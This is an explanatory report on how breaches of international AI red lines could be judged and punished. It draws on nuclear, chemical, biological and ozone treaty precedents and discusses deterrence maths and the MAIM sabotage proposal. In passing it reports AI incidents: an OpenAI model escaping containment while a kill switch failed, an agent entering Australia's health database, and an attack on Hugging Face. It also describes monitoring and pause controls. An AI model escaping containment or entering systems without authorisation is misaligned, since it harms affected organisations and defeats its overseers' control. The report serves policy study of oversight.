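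France wants common rules and has pursued them at the UN and through a smaller coalition. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and create a global governance mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, put more emphasis on governments' duty to make AI safe and companies transparent, and said the full benefits of AI depend on regulation.

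A coalition like the one behind the Paris Call can act without waiting for the US and China. Its members could agree on a definition of a breach and require any company that sells to them to accept an independent ruling. Like the EU's law, though, this requirement would do little about a model that a foreign developer kept in its own country. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's own processes might eventually converge at the UN, but for now they run separately.

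On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That oversight could include ruling on breaches, and it is the part of his proposal the US is most likely to resist. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The Global Dialogue has only one session scheduled before the deadline.

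## How do arms control and environmental treaties decide that a party has broken the rules?

Courts seldom decide whether a country has broken a treaty on weapons or pollution. Usually, technical staff gather the evidence, and a committee or conference of governments decides whether it shows a violation. Treaties differ widely in how easily an accused country or its allies can block either step.

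### Nuclear safeguards and Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the US, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons.

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 governments. If the Board agrees that the country has broken the rules, it calls on the country to correct the problem "forthwith" and reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance, and the agency's members can suspend the country's membership rights. The Security Council decides whether to impose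 harsher penalties.

"Non-compliance" has no agreed definition. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, considers this surprising because a finding of non-compliance can lead to a country's referral to the Security Council. He interprets the term as a serious breach that bears on the treaty's purpose. By his count, the IAEA had reported six countries for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

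The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement recognized that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, so they let the Board act if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone into weapons. A country can therefore face action for failing to account for its uranium, even if no one can show where the uranium went. But to find that a country has diverted material, Carlson says, the Board needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, and the agency must first seriously consider any reasonable explanation.

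The Board used both routes against Iran on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and the director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that these sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 was non-compliance and that the agency could not rule out diversion to weapons.

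No single government could have blocked the IAEA's finding that Iran had failed to fulfill its nuclear inspection obligations. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 abstained and two did not vote, DW reported.

But the Board put off the report to the Security Council, although under the statute it "shall" make one. In the same resolution it supported talks between Iran and the United States, so it probably delayed the report to leave room for them. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US later joined in bombing Iran's enrichment plants. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised force.

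Before the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, inspectors could account for the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation and kept them away from the bombed sites, so they could no longer do so. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the missing stock includes 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and possibly enough for ten bombs.

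Further resolutions did not restore access. When the Board passed one in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board noted that Iran had corrected nothing in a year (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), but still did not send the report. On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, the Board voted to send it, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

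By then, each side had an argument about inspectors' access. Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The US, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that Grossi had repeatedly said there was no technical obstacle. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that by then inspectors had spent the latest quarter visiting only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

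The Security Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. The Board had last reported Iran in 2006, in much the same way, but the permanent members were then willing to act together. The Council ordered Iran to halt parts of its nuclear programme, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not.

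### A veto turned round

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism, known as "snapback", for getting round the veto in the UN Security Council. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

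France, Germany and Britain used the mechanism, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Russia and China call this illegal. They could not stop the sanctions, but they have made compliance harder to monitor. A panel of experts was supposed to do the monitoring, but its proposed members never won approval. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. The American delegate said the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia told the Council its business with the Iranian nuclear programme had ended in October 2025.

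The General Assembly now has to debate every Security Council veto within ten working days. It can make the vetoing countries give their reasons but cannot override the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China blamed the impasse over Iran on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes "in the midst of negotiations".

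Snapback depended on an unusual bargain in which Russia and China, as part of a deal they wanted, agreed in advance to let earlier sanctions return. Governments could write a similar default into an AI treaty, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which country would be accused first.

### Chemical weapons: whether, and then who

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits declared military sites and commercial chemical plants.

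A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on its territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and only the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused country may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. After the inspectors report, the Executive Council decides whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection.

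No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, might have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and could expect a request in return. The challenge inspection is one of the strongest inspection powers that states have ever accepted, but they did not use it even during a war in which a member repeatedly used chemical weapons.

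In Syria, the government and its opponents accused each other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether such weapons had been used, but the mission's mandate did not let it say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigative mechanism to identify those responsible.

The joint team found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine several times and that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard, according to Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms*. In October and November 2017, around the time the team blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed three resolutions to extend the team's mandate. The team shut down, and although its findings stayed on the record, no one could add to them.

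The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW and later a signatory of the Global Call, described the lack of attribution as a "major gap". Britain and 30 other countries took the problem to a June 2018 special session of the convention's members, where no country has a veto. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, opponents lost five votes to amend the British draft, and Burundi put forward a rival text. The members adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24.

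The result was the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. OPCW (2019) limited the team to attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and where the joint mechanism had not already determined who was responsible. The 2018 session also asked the OPCW to develop a general capability for future cases elsewhere, as SIPRI's *Strengthening global regimes* (2020) notes.

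In its first report, in April 2020, the OPCW's investigation team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had carried out sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017 (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*). That standard is well below what a criminal court would need to convict. Because the team is not a court, its report bound nobody until governments acted on it.

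The OPCW's Executive Council voted to condemn the attacks and, HSToday reported, concluded that Syria must have failed to declare and destroy all its weapons. It gave Syria 90 days to correct this. Syria did not, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the convention's members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* had pointed out the year before that no member had ever been held to account in this way.

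Russia and its allies objected that a majority had given a technical body a power that the convention never mentions. They had some reason to complain, since the OPCW had usually worked by consensus, but consensus would have given Syria a veto over any finding against it. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* that the members' five-yearly review ended without an agreed text, partly because of this dispute over attribution.

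### Biological weapons: a complaint with nobody to investigate it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. When more than 60 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Nobody had the power to inspect the site, and the cause stayed in dispute until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

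A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can ask for a consultative meeting under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the US of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, but the meeting could not reach a firm conclusion. Under Article VI, a member can instead complain to the UN Security Council, and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

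Russia was the first country to use Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, alleging that American-funded Ukrainian laboratories were doing military biological work. The US and Ukraine said the laboratories tracked diseases and protected public health. UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

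Russia began with a consultative meeting in Geneva in September 2022, which ended without agreement. In October it filed the complaint and proposed a commission of all 15 Security Council members. The Council voted on 2 November. China sided with Russia, the US, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal got two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

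The ten abstentions probably reflect doubt about Russia's evidence, which it presented in the middle of its invasion of Ukraine. The proposed commission was also poorly designed, because both the accuser and one of the accused would have sat on it. But the Council was voting only on whether to investigate. Without an inquiry, the United States was not cleared, and Russia could keep repeating the charge. A standing team of inspectors would have been useful here, perhaps most of all to an innocent country.

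The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons, but has no equivalent power to investigate their development. The Russian complaint was mainly about development, and most AI capability lines would also apply at that stage.

### The Montreal Protocol: help before penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined. Each country reports how much of each substance it made, imported and exported during the year, and the treaty's secretariat detects ordinary breaches mostly by comparing these figures with the country's limits.

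If a country's figures don't meet the treaty's requirements, the secretariat asks for an explanation and passes the case to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten governments elected for two-year terms. Another country can also raise a case, and a country can report itself. The country concerned may explain its position but cannot help draft or adopt the recommendations, even if it belongs to the committee. The committee looks for an "amicable solution", usually a plan with yearly targets. The Meeting of the Parties then makes the formal decision.

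The parties have agreed on a list of responses. The first is help, in the form of money, training and technology, and the second is a caution. The last resort is to suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

In 1995, Russia and several neighbouring countries warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline for giving up CFCs. Over Russia's objections, the parties tied financial help to better reporting and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Foreign donors then paid to close the factories. Russia stayed in the treaty and stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

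This approach suits countries that want to comply but can't afford to. It also helped that firms could buy substitutes for CFCs, so few governments had much to gain from cheating. An AI company that crosses a line to get ahead of its rivals doesn't lack money or training, so offering it help wouldn't remove its reason for crossing. Help would make more sense for a government whose regulator has no staff able to test a model.

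Self-reported figures also miss anything a government conceals or doesn't know about. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later other scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Illegal producers, rather than the Chinese government, seem to have been responsible. Emissions fell after the government cracked down, but the parties never formally found China in breach.

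### One president's red line

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that a red line for the US in Syria would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He had set the rule, his intelligence agencies would find the facts, and he would decide whether Syria had broken the rule.

Obama's wording caused trouble even before the large attack. In April 2013 the White House told senators that its agencies believed, with varying confidence, that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. It was unclear whether small-scale use counted as "a whole bunch", and the administration asked for more evidence. In June it said it was now sure, and promised more military support to the opposition.

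On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The US government said the attack killed more than 1,400 people and blamed the Syrian army, while Russia blamed the rebels. UN inspectors were already in the city investigating earlier allegations, and in September they confirmed that someone had used sarin on a large scale. Their mandate, like that of the later Fact-Finding Mission, did not allow them to say who was responsible.

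Other countries did not have to accept the American finding. The British parliament voted against joining a strike, with many members recalling the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it never gave. He also began to present the rule as not his alone, telling reporters that "the world set a red line". This was partly true, because Syria had long been bound by a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, but nobody else had promised to act if the ban was broken.

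Russia and the US then negotiated a settlement under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons. Chemical attacks continued nonetheless, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* records. A single leader can rule on a breach faster than a committee can, but has to persuade everyone whose help the response requires.

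| Case | Who detects | Who finds the facts | Who determines a breach | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors; national intelligence | IAEA inspectors | Board of Governors, by majority | Security Council, subject to veto |
| Chemical attacks in Syria | Victims, journalists, governments | OPCW teams | Executive Council and conference of members, by vote | The same bodies (loss of rights); Security Council for anything more |
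| Biological weapons | Any member | Nobody, unless the Security Council orders an inquiry | Nobody named | Security Council, subject to veto |
| Montreal Protocol | Secretariat, from national reports | Secretariat and Implementation Committee | Meeting of the Parties | The parties: help, cautions, then loss of rights |
| US warning to Syria | US intelligence | US intelligence; UN inspectors on whether sarin was used | The president | The president, who chose to ask Congress |

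### Keeping the evidence apart from the vote

When technical staff make the findings and governments vote afterwards, the findings stand even if the vote fails. China's vote in the Security Council, for example, doesn't change the finding that Iran has uranium unaccounted for. If IAEA Board members had to vote on how much uranium was missing, Iran's allies would presumably support a figure that suited Iran.

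Governments can limit what inspectors investigate too narrowly, though. Who fired a rocket is as much a question of fact as what was in it, but for years governments kept inspectors from investigating who was responsible because the answer would be embarrassing. This let them all condemn a chemical attack without accusing anyone. An AI treaty could have the same problem if its experts could report that AI agents had broken into a hospital's network but not whose agents they were.

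Fact-finders also need a mandate that the accused country's allies can't cancel. The joint mechanism in Syria needed the Security Council to renew it, so one permanent member could end it with a veto. The team that replaced it is part of the OPCW's own staff, and member states fund it from a budget they can adopt by majority vote.

The simplest way to prevent a veto from blocking a finding that a party has broken the rules is to give the decision to a body without a veto, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. The Montreal Protocol goes further by excluding the accused party from the committee's deliberations. The nuclear rules also let the IAEA's Board act when compliance can't be verified, so a country can't avoid a finding just by refusing inspectors access. Baker and colleagues' suggestion that inspectors could hold an AI developer's refusal against it follows the same principle.

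None of these mechanisms guarantees a response. The IAEA's Board ruled against Iran over the objections of Russia and China, and 17 months later inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium than on the day of the vote. Much of that was due to the war, so Iran is a poor test of what the ruling alone could do. Still, the IAEA itself can do little to a country that is willing to tolerate a finding of non-compliance.

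### Where the comparison with AI fails

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA never has to rule on whether the United States or China has illegally built a bomb, because the treaty recognizes both as nuclear powers. An AI inspectorate would do most of its work in those two countries. Its closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member, but the OPCW has imposed only one serious penalty, on Syria, a country with few powerful allies.

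All these treaties bind states, while the most capable AI systems mostly belong to companies. This difference matters, but treaties can still reach companies through their governments. National laws require chemical firms to accept OPCW inspectors, and China had to deal with the producers of CFC-11. With AI, it would be harder to find inspectors who knew as much about a frontier model as its developer, and a government might prefer not to look too closely at a company on which its economy or army depended.

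Compliance is harder to verify for software than for physical materials such as uranium and nerve agents, or the plants that make them. Inspectors could watch Syria's declared stockpile leave the country, and the IAEA's statute even allows the agency to ask for its nuclear material back. But a developer could delete a forbidden AI system in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a hidden drive. A model's weights also give off nothing that a monitoring station in another country could detect, unlike the CFC-11 that stations in South Korea and Japan picked up. Verification researchers therefore concentrate on chips and data centres.

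Arms control treaties also tend to prohibit things and actions, not abilities. Japan has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to build nuclear weapons, but it complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it hasn't built any. Several of the Beijing red lines would forbid the ability itself, although the skill that lets a model carry out a cyberattack might also help it find and repair weaknesses. The Biological Weapons Convention faces the most similar problem, since a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon. Under the convention, whether the work is allowed depends on its purpose, and members have never managed to agree on inspections.

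These procedures are also slow. The OPCW's members took four years to punish Syria, and the IAEA's Board took more than a year to forward its own finding on Iran. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in nine months of 2026. At the pace of these treaties, a ruling on a forbidden model could come after its developer had replaced it.

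## What response would follow a breach, and would the threat of it deter anyone?

The red-line declarations contain few details about penalties, so the response to a breach would depend mostly on who discovered it and what powers they already had.

### From a correction to an attack

The table lists possible responses roughly in order of severity. The speeds are estimates, based where possible on events in 2026, and assume that whoever gives the order has already decided a breach occurred.

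| Response | Who could order it today | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Correction, such as a new safeguard | The company; the European Commission, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Hours to weeks for a company; months for the Commission |
| Halt to training or deployment | The company; the Commission can restrict a model's availability, but its power over research is doubtful | Under a minute to days for a company; months for the Commission |
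| Withdrawal of a model | The company; the Commission; in effect the US Commerce Department, through export licences | Within a day in the US; months in the EU |
| Fine | The Commission and national authorities in the EU; courts in some US states | Months to years, including appeals |
| Loss of market access | Each government, for its own market | Weeks for an emergency order; years for a new law |
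| Export controls on chips or models | The exporting country's government | Days |
| Sanctions | A government, under its own law; the Security Council, subject to veto | Days for one government; weeks or never for the Council |
| Sabotage | A government, in secret | Hours if its hackers already have access; months if not |
| Force | A government claiming self-defence; the Security Council, subject to veto | Hours to days for a government with forces in range |

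The table's order is only approximate. A company that had to withdraw its most popular model for a month would probably lose far more than any penalty California could seek for one violation. The responses lower down also tend to hurt more people who had nothing to do with the breach.

Companies can respond to a breach fastest. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the control system fails. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed during the September incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Regulators don't have their own access to these controls, so they would have to order the company to use them.

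Export controls can work almost as fast. They did against Anthropic in June 2026, but only because the company obeyed. The US government could withhold chips from a Chinese laboratory, which would slow future training, but the laboratory could keep running the model that had crossed the line.

### When a state judges for itself

When no tribunal has jurisdiction, international law lets a state judge for itself whether another state has broken an international duty. If it concludes that the other state has, it can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement.

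The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, and Tams (2002) records that the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments. But Chatham House says the article recognising the right to take countermeasures is generally considered customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

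Before responding, the injured state must offer to negotiate and demand that the other state comply. It cannot use force, and it must direct its response at the responsible state. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require the response to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The response is meant to make the other state comply and repair the damage, not to punish it, so the injured state should choose measures it can reverse and end them once they have worked. It must also suspend them if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a tribunal whose decisions bind both states.

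A state that takes countermeasures based on its own judgement that another state has committed a breach "does so at its own risk", according to the International Law Commission. If it was wrong about the breach, its countermeasures are unlawful, even if the mistake was sincere. In 1978, for example, France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller planes in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to bar some Air France flights. Arbitrators later found that France had broken the two countries' aviation agreement and that the American response was proportionate. If they had found no breach by France, the United States would have been in the wrong.

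These rules would not help Australia much in a dispute over the OpenAI agent that entered its health statistics database. Australia would have to show that the US government itself had broken a duty, as it would at the International Court of Justice, and the known harm was too small to justify more than a small response. Countermeasures also favour powerful states, because a small country that suspends a trade obligation to the United States may suffer more than its target. The Commission accepted that such inequalities make abuse more likely.

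Countermeasures are an even worse fit for capability lines, because a model that is merely able to copy itself may not have injured any particular state. The International Law Commission called countermeasures by uninjured states controversial, described the practice as "embryonic" and left open whether such states may take them.

States can do a lot without showing a breach, however. Retorsion is the legal term for unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as many embargoes, cuts in voluntary aid or limits on diplomatic contacts. A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival unless it has promised to. But it doesn't have to say what the rival must do to end the embargo, so the threat may do little to enforce a particular red line.

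A treaty can replace these default rules. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need authorisation before retaliating for a proven breach of its rules. Governments could put the same requirement in an AI agreement, but someone would then have to grant or refuse permission.

### A simple deterrence calculation

A threat deters a developer who weighs costs and benefits only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from crossing the line:

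*d* × *r* × *s* × *P* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *r* is the chance that a body then rules it a breach, and *s* is the chance that a response follows the ruling. *P* is how much the developer loses from the penalty, and *G* is how much it gains from the breach.

Suppose the three chances are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, the penalty is 40 and the gain is 10. These numbers are invented, and the penalty and gain could be in hundreds of millions of dollars. The chance of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected penalty is 4, which is less than the gain, and deterrence fails. If the chance of a determination rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the expected penalty becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 14.4, which is more than the gain.

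Perfect detection would raise the original figure only to 5, and a guaranteed response would raise it to 8, so neither would be enough alone. A government that relied only on harsher penalties would need a penalty above 100. The determination is the weakest step in this example, and deterrence begins to work once the chance of a determination exceeds 0.625.

The example assumes that the determination is the weak step, but a real case may have a different one. With Iran, it was the response. If the chance of a response is only 0.1, the expected penalty is 2.88 even with a 0.9 chance of a determination. A new tribunal would then add very little deterrence.

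Existing fines look weak by this measure. California's maximum of $1 million per violation cannot by itself deter a violation worth more than that to the developer, even if punishment is certain. If a developer risks a €600 million fine in the EU and has a 10% chance of being punished, its expected fine is €60 million, which it might accept in order to release a valuable model early.

### What the calculation leaves out

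The condition assumes that somebody chooses to cross the line, but no one at OpenAI decided that hacking Hugging Face was worth the likely penalty. Penalties can still reduce accidents by making precautions worth their cost. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 5%. If each incident carries an expected penalty of 14.4, the safeguard saves 0.15 × 14.4 = 2.16, so the company has a reason to buy it. If the expected penalty is 4, the safeguard saves only 0.6, which is less than it costs.

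A penalty imposed after a breach also cannot recall published weights or undo an epidemic, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. When a breach could cause irreversible harm on that scale, a threat that deters nine breaches out of ten may not be enough, which is a strong argument for requiring approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

A developer that expects to win a race to superintelligence may not expect anyone to be able to punish it afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear power strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

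(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize must exceed 102 if a strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. Secure retaliation therefore makes waiting the safer choice.

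In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting offers no such safety, because the winner either controls its AI and dominates everyone else, or loses control and causes a catastrophe that its rivals suffer too. A developer that believed it had a 60% chance of becoming too powerful to punish would discount the expected penalty from 14.4 to about 5.8.

This result rests on the disputed assumption that the winner gains complete dominance. But deterrence depends on what the developer believes, and a leader who wrongly expects to dominate the world will be as hard to deter as one who is right.

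### Sabotage without a judge

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence that doesn't need anyone to rule on a breach. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

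Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to give it dominance or escape its control. They would first spy on the project, then try covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, says bombing would probably be unnecessary.

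Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime described by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect an attack on its AI project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Each government would therefore define the line, collect the evidence, rule on the breach and carry out the response itself, and no other government could veto its decision. MAIM needs no treaty to begin, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it largely describes the world as it is, since governments can already sabotage each other's projects. They expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

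*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to prevent mistakes. Governments would make clear in advance how they might escalate, and would build unfortified data centres far from cities. Inspectors could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, and governments could build jointly operated off-switches. Under MAIM, governments would then have a way to find facts, but no one to settle a dispute over what the facts meant.

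#### Is there a line to enforce?

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state could approach fully automated AI research in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the proposal circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar objection.

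In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that they do draw a line, at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. MIRI worries that this process could produce superintelligence before anyone responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years. They add that ambiguity can be useful. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive, and laws routinely use vague words such as "reasonable".

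The legal comparison weakens the case for MAIM, because "reasonable" constrains people partly through courts that decide what it means in a particular case, and MAIM has no such court. The nuclear threat is also easier to interpret, since a government can hardly miss the collapse of its power grid. METR and Anthropic struggled to agree on how much AI had accelerated one company's research even though both had its internal data, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know much less.

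#### Would sabotage deter, or escalate?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state, because developers can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. To do enough harm, governments might have to attack targets beyond the AI project, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

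Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argued, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because sabotage adds no further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply. If the project is worth 10 and rivals have a 90% chance of destroying it, racing still has an expected value of 1, before subtracting the project's cost, while stopping has a value of zero.

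Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against such a state. It would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that premature attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of their proposal in particular. They would rather have governments discuss thresholds in advance than improvise during a crisis.

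That is a reasonable answer to critics who have no alternative, but it leaves a tension in the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival could learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. Yet the original paper recommends covert attacks partly because engineers could mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, in which case the rival government wouldn't learn that it had crossed one.

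Nuclear powers would also struggle to make the most violent forms of MAIM believable as threats against each other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over research that still looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat would then be most credible at the most dangerous moment. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that a race without deterrence also raises the risk of escalation.

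In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and data centres that can survive an attack. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike routine. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want more resilient AI systems and no disruption to American progress.

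The two camps therefore disagree about whether states should fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortification a provocation because it protects a bid for dominance, while Mazarr considers it reassuring because it makes a surprise attack pointless. Much depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, no single advance is worth a war. If one state could leap ahead in a few months, a promise not to interfere would be very hard to keep.

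MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the rules on countermeasures. A state can take countermeasures only after a wrongful act, and no treaty currently prohibits developing superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war and that sabotage would be self-defence. But the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and most governments would find it hard to argue that a training run is an armed attack.

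### Fixed responses and false alarms

Governments and companies can decide how to respond to an alarm in advance or case by case. OpenAI has adopted something close to an automatic response for its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts staff to a likely violation of an important security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

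Under this rule, doubt leads to a halt, whereas in most courts it helps the accused. A response under the rule should also be much faster than OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, which took eight days. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

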